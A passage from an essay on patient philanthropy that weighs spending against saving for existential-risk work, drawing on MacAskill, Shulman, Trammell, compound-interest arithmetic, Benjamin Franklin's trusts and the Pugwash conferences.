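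A donor who expects values to change without improving has less reason to wait. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that her heirs have an 80% chance of doing 20% more good with her money than she would, and a 20% chance of spending it on something she thinks worthless. Leaving them the money is then worth 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96, times as much as using it herself, so the risk of bad heirs outweighs the likely improvement. If in the bad case they would do as much harm as she would have done good, the figure drops to 0.76.

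We should also be suspicious of how neat the past trend looks, because we measure moral progress by our own values. People in the past will tend to look better the closer their views were to ours. Even if values had changed at random for four hundred years, we would see rough progress towards the present, because the changes would have ended at our values. A Jesuit from 1600 would see the same four centuries as a moral collapse. If values are changing at random, they will move away from ours in the future.

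Moral views probably haven't changed entirely at random. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about enslaved people, and they lost many arguments. To the extent that better facts and open debate changed people's minds, MacAskill can reasonably expect them to keep doing so. But that depends on open debate continuing. A donor who thinks a permanent dictatorship is one of the main dangers can't also assume that her heirs will be free to improve their morals.

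MacAskill now seems less confident about this. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, an overview of essays he published in 2025, he argues that the best possible future is a narrow target and that humanity may well miss it. He could still think that later generations will be wiser than ours, but that may not be enough to reach that future. If it isn't, we have more reason to try to influence where they end up.

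### What MacAskill thinks now

Even in 2019 MacAskill wanted longtermists to divide their efforts between the near future and the far future. He has since moved towards his critics. The economist Robin Hanson, in his review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, reads MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* as claiming that the next century or so is the most important time in human history.

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill explained why he had changed his mind. He used to rely on what forecasters call the outside view, which means starting from the low odds that any given person lives at a crucial time and assuming that long-run trends will continue. The inside view means reasoning from how a particular thing works, such as how fast a virus spreads or how quickly companies are adding computing power. He said that in his informal checks, the inside view had produced better predictions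 about the coronavirus, its vaccines, solar power and AI.

This is not very strong evidence. He said he wished he had done the test more formally, and without a written record, hindsight could easily have made the successful predictions stand out. He also admitted that superforecasters, people with excellent records at prediction, don't share many of his current views. His other argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's record, is that companies are currently taking AI from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, and they can do that only once. Progress should therefore be unusually fast while it happens, and he thinks this makes the next five to ten years "a special time".

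If he is right, knowledge is about to grow faster than ever, which sounds like an even better reason to wait. MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written with Fin Moorhouse, discusses exactly this. They think AI could soon do a century's worth of research in under ten years. Many people who expect this conclude that we need only make sure that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, shares our aims. We can then leave the other problems to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems and reject it for others:

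| Problem | Can we leave it until later? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for new drugs by hand | Mostly | AI will soon do so much more that early work hardly matters |
| Nanotechnology | Mostly, though a few people should study it | It will probably arrive late |
| Stopping a small group from using AI to seize a country | No | It could happen before superintelligence can help, and the group might then control the superintelligence |
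| Rules for outer space | No | Governments may agree on new ones by around 2027, and the last major treaty has stood for almost 60 years |
| Training officials and choosing responsible leaders | No | Both take years, however clever the machines are |
| A deal between the United States and China to share power | No | Whoever wins the race will have no reason to share |

In the last row, the growth of knowledge does harm. While neither country knows who will win, each should prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of it, so both have a reason to sign a deal. Once they know, the country that will win no longer has that reason. A donor who waited for better information about the race would have waited until the deal was impossible. Similarly, in 1970 Lederberg wanted to ban germ weapons before anyone could be sure they worked.

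MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask us to imagine the scientific and political changes of the last hundred years squeezed into the decade after 1925. They say people could have prepared in some ways, but that many of the main challenges and new ideas were "not even close to foreseeable", even for someone trying hard. This may well be true of the century as a whole, which included the internet, game theory and the oral contraceptive, but it is less true of existential risks. By 1925 people had read about atomic war in Wells and seen Čapek's robots on stage, and diplomats were signing a ban on germ warfare.

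The paper partly supports what he told Shulman about neglected fields. He and Moorhouse write that almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protection digital people should have, and that few experts work on the law of outer space. In the interview, he recalled attending seminars in 2012 and 2013 on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which he found frustrating and expected to have little effect. He now thinks that work was enormously influential, and he hopes to do the same for other subjects. New fields did appear, as he predicted, but his reason for working on them now, while hardly anyone else does, is very close to Shulman's reason for preferring 1960.

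*Persistent Path-Dependence*, one of his 2025 essays, estimates that the variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so a fall means that some of what is now undecided will have been settled. He expects most of the fall to come from something other than extinction or AI takeover. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of the essay, mentions AI-enforced institutions, a worldwide concentration of power and the first immortal beings. He says he isn't very confident about any of this. But if a third is roughly right, two-thirds of the variance will be left in 2100, so a donor who agrees with him has good reason to spend heavily now and some reason to leave money to whoever is around then.

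## The arithmetic of acting then against saving for later

Even if a dollar could do more good in 1960 than it can now, an altruist then might have been right to save it, because by now she would have had many dollars. To compare spending with saving, we need to know how fast her savings would have grown, how likely they were to survive, and how much more good a dollar did in 1960 than it does now. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the calculation is simple enough to try with several values.

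### What growth is worth

Money that earns 5% a year after inflation doubles about every 14 years, so a dollar becomes about $17,000 in two centuries. MacAskill also calculates that if the fund's return is one percentage point above the growth rate of the world economy, the fund's share of the economy becomes only about seven times as large over the same period (1.01^200 ≈ 7.3).

Which figure matters depends on what the money will buy. The 17,000-fold figure is right for something that costs the same in two centuries as it does today. But work on existential risk consists mostly of people's time, and salaries rise as economies grow, so the fund could hire far fewer than 17,000 times as many researchers. If it had to outspend opponents who were also getting richer, the sevenfold figure would be closer.

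Robin Hanson was already urging donors to save now and give later before the effective altruism movement existed. He argues that a donor who cares equally about people at all times can help more of them by letting her money earn interest first. He has sometimes said that waiting requires an interest rate above zero, which fits a donor whose costs stay the same, and sometimes that it requires one above the economy's growth rate, which fits a donor who needs a larger share of the economy.

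In *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Philip Trammell (2020) gives a different reason to wait. Interest is partly a payment for waiting, since most people would rather have things now. A donor who doesn't mind when people benefit receives this payment without losing anything by waiting. Trammell concludes that such donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

One objection to saving for later is that the people a donor wants to help could invest the money themselves. In an example from *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, a donor gives $10 billion to poor people through the charity GiveDirectly. If they invested it all at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion in a hundred years. If they would rather spend it on a roof, it is hard to see why the donor should decide to invest it instead. This is a good argument about poverty, but it is weak here because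 most of the people who would benefit from preventing extinction haven't been born, so they can't be given money to invest.

### A unit saved in 1960

Suppose a fund earns a return of *r* a year, has a chance *δ* each year of losing everything, and lasts *T* years. Each unit saved is then worth, in expectation,

((1 + *r*) × (1 − *δ*))^*T*

For a fund that ran from 1960 to 2020 with a 5% return and a 2% yearly chance of total loss, growth multiplies the money by 18.7, and the chance of surviving all 60 years is 30%. The product is about 5.6. (The altruist's heirs would never actually receive 5.6 units. They would have a 30% chance of 18.7 and a 70% chance of nothing.)

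If each extra unit of money does as much good as the last, she should have spent at once only if a unit did more than 5.6 times as much good in 1960 as in 2020. If she had just a 30% chance of picking the right danger, and a wrong pick achieved nothing, a unit spent on the right danger in 1960 had to do more than about 19 times as much good as one spent in 2020 (5.6 / 0.3).

That is a fair test only if people in 2020 always choose correctly. If they choose correctly with probability *q* and she does with probability *p*, a right pick in 1960 has to do 5.6 × *q* / *p* times as much good as a right pick in 2020. This formula fits MacAskill's example of the value of information, in which one person has a 60% chance of choosing well and a later one has an 80% chance. He left out growth, and including it changes the result a lot.

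| Chance of a right pick in 1960 | Chance in 2020 | How much more good a right pick in 1960 must do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 7.4 times |
| 30% | 45% | 8.3 times |
| 30% | 100% | 18.5 times |
| 1% | 40% | 222 times |

In the first row, better knowledge multiplies the value of waiting by only 1.3, while interest multiplies it by 5.6, even after allowing for the risk of loss. So the dispute about foresight matters less to the altruist of 1960 than one might expect, unless her chance of picking well was tiny.

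The value in 2020 of a unit saved in 1960 depends heavily on the return and the risk of loss. This table gives that value under other assumptions.

| Return after inflation | 0.5% yearly chance of loss | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.4 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 13.8 | 5.6 | 0.9 |
| 7% | 42.9 | 17.2 | 2.7 |

An investor in American shares would have earned somewhat more than 5% over those years. But nobody in 1960 knew that, and someone who chose another country's shares could have earned much less.

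People also didn't know that the world would get through the Cold War. If humanity's half-life was 20 years, the most hopeful of the estimates Platt reported, the chance of surviving to 2020 was one in eight, so a unit saved at 5% has an expected value of 2.3 units even if nothing else can go wrong. With a half-life of 10 years, the expected value is 0.3. People who took these estimates seriously had good reason to spend quickly, although their savings would have turned out fine.

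Rising salaries also weaken the case for saving. If the cost of a researcher grows by 2% a year, the 5.6 units pay for only 1.7 times as many researchers as one unit did in 1960. If costs grow as fast as the world economy, which MacAskill says is growing at about 3.5% a year, the figure drops to 0.7, so saving pays for fewer researchers than spending in 1960 would have. As a rough rule, saving buys more only if the annual return exceeds the growth in costs plus the yearly chance of loss.

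Crowding has the same effect. In the earlier example of a field that grew a hundredfold, she needed only a 0.4% chance of spending well to match us. If she could have invested the money instead, she needed a 2.2% chance to beat a fund worth 5.6 units, or 22% if a lack of tools made her work only a tenth as useful. Someone who worked on germ weapons might well have met the higher threshold, but for AI it is a close call.

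### When extra money does less and less

The arithmetic so far assumes that the altruist either spends everything or saves everything. Real donors can do some of each, and usually should, because they run out of excellent projects to fund.

Trammell's model handles this. A donor starts with a budget *B* and spends at a rate *x_t* at time *t*, while the rest earns interest at the rate *r*. The number *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly extra spending loses its effect. The good done at each moment is

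*u*(*x_t*) = *x_t*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*), or ln *x_t* if *γ* = 1

If *γ* is 0, every unit does as much good as the one before. If *γ* is 1, returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending does the same amount of good.

MacAskill's influentialness enters as a scale factor, *h_t*, that multiplies the good done at each time. The donor chooses when to spend so as to make this total as large as possible:

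∫ e^(−*δt*) × *h_t* × *u*(*x_t*) d*t*

Her total spending, discounted back to the start at the interest rate, can't exceed *B*. The term with *δ* gives less weight to whatever happens later. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2024) uses *δ* for impatience and cites a survey of donors in the effective altruism movement, in which 44% of the 377 who answered said they had no such preference for the present. For them, *δ* contains only the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. MacAskill also includes the risk of extinction in *δ*.

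When influence is the same at all times, the best plan is to spend a fixed fraction of the remaining money each year:

*α* = (*rγ* − *r* + *δ*) / *γ*

With a return of 5% and a 2% chance of loss, the formula gives 3.5% a year if *γ* is 2, 2% if *γ* is 1, and minus 1% if *γ* is 0.5. In the last case no best plan exists, because waiting another year always looks better than spending, and a donor who followed the formula would never give anything.

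With logarithmic returns, *α* equals *δ* whatever the interest rate, because a fund that grows tenfold adds the same amount of good whether the donor put in a little or a lot. Shulman guessed in 2019 that the effective altruism movement was spending perhaps 1% to 2% of its resources a year, or less, if those resources include the future earnings of current and future members. By this rule, the movement was already about as patient as it should have been.

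He also used logarithmic returns to answer MacAskill's suggestion that altruists should save for the most influential time. If one period is ten times as influential as another, he pointed out, it should get ten times the spending. Ignoring interest, a donor with 110 units to divide between two such periods should spend 100 in the influential one and 10 in the other. The good done by the last unit spent in each period is the period's relative influence divided by the amount spent there. This is 10/100 in one and 1/10 in the other, so moving a unit either way gains nothing. Spending all 110 in the influential period would leave the other period's first and most useful projects unfunded.

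The factor of ten depends on *γ*. The influential period gets about 3 times the spending if *γ* is 2 and 100 times if *γ* is 0.5. As *γ* approaches zero, it gets nearly all the spending.

Suppose the altruist of 1960 can divide her money between 1960 and 2020, with logarithmic returns to spending and a 30% chance that her savings survive. If the two years are equally influential, she should spend 77% of the money in 1960, whereas with constant returns she should save it all. If 1960 is ten times as influential as 2020, she should spend 97% in 1960, and if it is a tenth as influential, she should spend 25%.

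Logarithmic returns suit a donor who pays for a whole field, as a donor to AI safety in 1960 would have done. By 2020 other people were funding the same work, so the donor could have spent a modest fund then without returns falling much. In that case, the donor should have paid for every project in 1960 that looked more than 5.6 times as good per dollar as spending in 2020, and saved the rest.

Other donors can also make waiting more attractive. Trammell shows that when a patient and an impatient donor care about the same cause, the patient one should spend nothing at first and let the impatient one fund it. He has suggested that if the two start with equal sums, the patient donor might wait about fifty years. For a cause as broad as making people richer, she might wait a thousand years, though he acknowledges that she would probably never reach the point of spending. Little of this applied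 to AI or biological weapons in 1960, because there were hardly any other donors to do the early spending.

### Franklin's two thousand pounds

Benjamin Franklin tried saving for posterity, and the results are known. According to DeLeon (1993), he got the idea from a French parody of his *Poor Richard*, in which a man called Fortunate Richard leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. Franklin wrote to thank the author.

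In 1789 Franklin added a codicil to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Each city was to lend the money at 5% to married craftsmen under 25 who were starting businesses. He expected each fund to hold £131,000 after a hundred years. The managers would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, by which time he expected it to have grown to £4,061,000. The city would get about a quarter of that and the state the remainder. Franklin planned no further, "not presuming to carry my views farther" (codicil, quoted in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General*, Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, 1993).

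| | Franklin's forecast per city | Boston | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 100 years | $582,000 | About $400,000 | About $100,000 |
| After 200 years | $18 million | $4.6 million | $2.3 million |

Some early loans went very well. HistoryNet mentions a bricklayer, Charles Wells, who borrowed $100 in 1808 and became mayor of Boston in 1831. But Philadelphia's managers let many loans go unpaid until it was too late to pursue the borrowers or their guarantors, according to *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*. In 1838 the Philadelphia fund's treasurer bought stock in the city gasworks, which PineStraw's *Follow the Money* says turned the fund into a tool of patronage. Boston's treasurer had moved much of its fund into a life insurance company in 1827, and the fund stayed ahead of Philadelphia's from then on.

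Boston's fund did better than Philadelphia's because its managers largely stopped lending to the young craftsmen Franklin had wanted to help. They made the last such loan in about 1886, when few apprentices were left. In *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, Yenawine (1995) criticises the managers in both cities for failing to keep the money on loan, but he told DeLeon that Philadelphia was closer to what Franklin wanted because it went on lending to individuals.

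Franklin's descendants sued for the money just as the first hundred years ended, but lost. Boston's aldermen claimed the right to manage it until a court ruled against them in 1903, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. The city spent the first payment on a technical school, which opened in 1908, seventeen years after the money was due.

People tried to commit the trust's money early when they found uses that seemed more urgent than waiting. In 1958 the state legislature tried to end the trust and give the rest to the school, after a commission argued that the country needed technicians for its scientific race with the Soviet Union. The court refused, reasoning that Franklin had also meant to make a gift to the city and the state after 200 years. In 1978 the court advised against a plan to promise the money to Boston University.

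In 1990, Philadelphia's mayor suggested spending the city's fund on a party featuring Ben Vereen and Aretha Franklin. The money went mostly to training for high school graduates instead. Boston gave its share to the technical school after all, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*.

Boston's fund earned less than MacAskill's 5%. In its first century it grew by about 4.6% a year, and American prices ended that century roughly where they had started. In its second century it grew by about 4% a year, but prices rose some fifteenfold, so the real return was only a little over 1%. At the end the fund held treasury bills and loans, but no shares. A dollar left in it for both centuries would have grown nearly 300-fold in real terms, compared with 17,000-fold at 5%. By coincidence, a 5% return with a 2% yearly chance of total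 loss also gives an expected value of about 300 times the original sum after 200 years.

Neither of Franklin's two trusts was lost, though. At a 2% yearly risk of loss, a fund has less than a 2% chance of lasting 200 years, and the chance that two independent funds both last that long is about 1 in 3,000. The survival of both trusts suggests that the true risk for trusts like these was lower, but people write about them partly because they survived, so they aren't a fair sample.

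### How savings get lost

The strongest practical objection to saving is that nobody has a reliable way to pass resources across centuries. An English donor in 1600 would have known this. For centuries rich people had endowed chantries, which paid priests to pray for their souls forever. In the 1540s the Crown decided that such prayers were superstition and took the endowments. These donors' plans failed because later people's morals had changed, and MacAskill hopes that morals will change again, though for the better.

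If someone in 1600 had saved the equivalent of £100,000 in today's money and earned 5% a year after inflation, the fund would have reached about £80 trillion by 2020, more than the world produced that year. No such fund exists, so either nobody managed to save for so long or the returns were far lower. A donor planning for centuries should worry about both possibilities.

MacAskill warns against being certain that very long-term saving must fail. If a fund has only a 1% chance of lasting 200 years but grows 17,000-fold when it does, each unit saved still has an expected value of 170 units. Long lists of failed endowments don't refute this, because we would see many failures even if one in a hundred succeeded. But nearly all the expected value comes from the rare fund that becomes enormous, and Shulman doubts that such a fund could use its wealth freely. He thinks a foundation with half the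 world's wealth would probably face new taxes, and that increasing its share of all wealth from 99% to 99.9% would hardly improve the future.

Governments often act long before a fund gets that big. When the banker Peter Thellusson died in 1797, he left about £600,000 to accumulate interest until every descendant alive at his death had died. Parliament was alarmed and restricted such schemes in 1800. His relatives spent decades in court, and by the time they divided the estate in 1859, it was not much larger than when he died.

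The altruist of 1960 would have faced a similar change in the law in 1969, when the United States began requiring private foundations to pay out a minimum amount each year, now roughly 5% of their assets. A foundation that earns 5% and pays out 5% doesn't grow. She could have avoided the minimum by using a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a public charity, but in 2021 two senators proposed rules to make money leave those accounts sooner. Trammell calculates that when impatient donors control most of a cause's money, a very patient donor with a small share would lose almost as much from a compulsory payout as from having everything confiscated.

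*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* points out that confiscation and changes of purpose lower a donor's expected return in ways that past market returns don't capture. A share index may do well for a century while the trustees of a particular fund spend the money on something else. Splitting the money among several funds makes it less likely that all of it will disappear, but it doesn't raise the average amount that survives.

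How a donor writes the trust deed affects the risk of such drift. If the altruist of 1960 had told her trustees to prevent nuclear war, they might have been unable to fund AI safety in 2020. Franklin's instructions were so exact that they went out of date within a century. If the altruist had instead told her trustees to protect humanity's future, they could have justified supporting almost any good cause. The vaguer deed is probably better for someone who expects her heirs to know more than she does, but its success depends heavily on which trustees she chooses.

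Donors can still try to save for later, and the charity Founders Pledge runs a Patient Philanthropy Fund for this purpose. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that no simple model or empirical finding shows how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time. A donor therefore lacks the most important number in the calculation for 1960.

### Saving in people

A donor can also invest in people who share her aims. Suppose a group of ten altruists forms in 1960, each member recruits one new person every ten years, and one member in twenty leaves each year. The group grows by 5% a year, as fast as the money did, and has about 187 members by 2020. If each member recruits one person every eight years instead, growth rises to 7.5% a year and the group reaches about 770.

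Growth like this can't go on forever, because a group eventually runs out of people who are easy to persuade. The group should then switch to financial assets, as Shulman advised for 1600.

People have some advantages over money in a bank. They can work on today's dangers while they recruit, and they can change their minds when they learn something. A movement is also harder for governments to confiscate than money. In 1773 the Pope abolished the Jesuits, and Catholic rulers kept the property they had seized from them. But Catherine the Great refused to enforce the ban in Russia, and Jesuits went on training new members there until a later pope restored the order in 1814.

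There was a good opportunity to invest in people just before 1960. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for 22 scientists to meet in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. Later Pugwash conferences, which won a Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, who also discussed germ weapons. Eaton would probably have done less good by buying shares for his heirs to spend in 2020.

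Pugwash kept its original purpose far better than Franklin's trusts did. But as a result, its members went on working mainly on weapons and gave little attention to thinking machines. An altruist who wanted a movement to find dangers nobody had listed yet would have had to pay some members to look for them.
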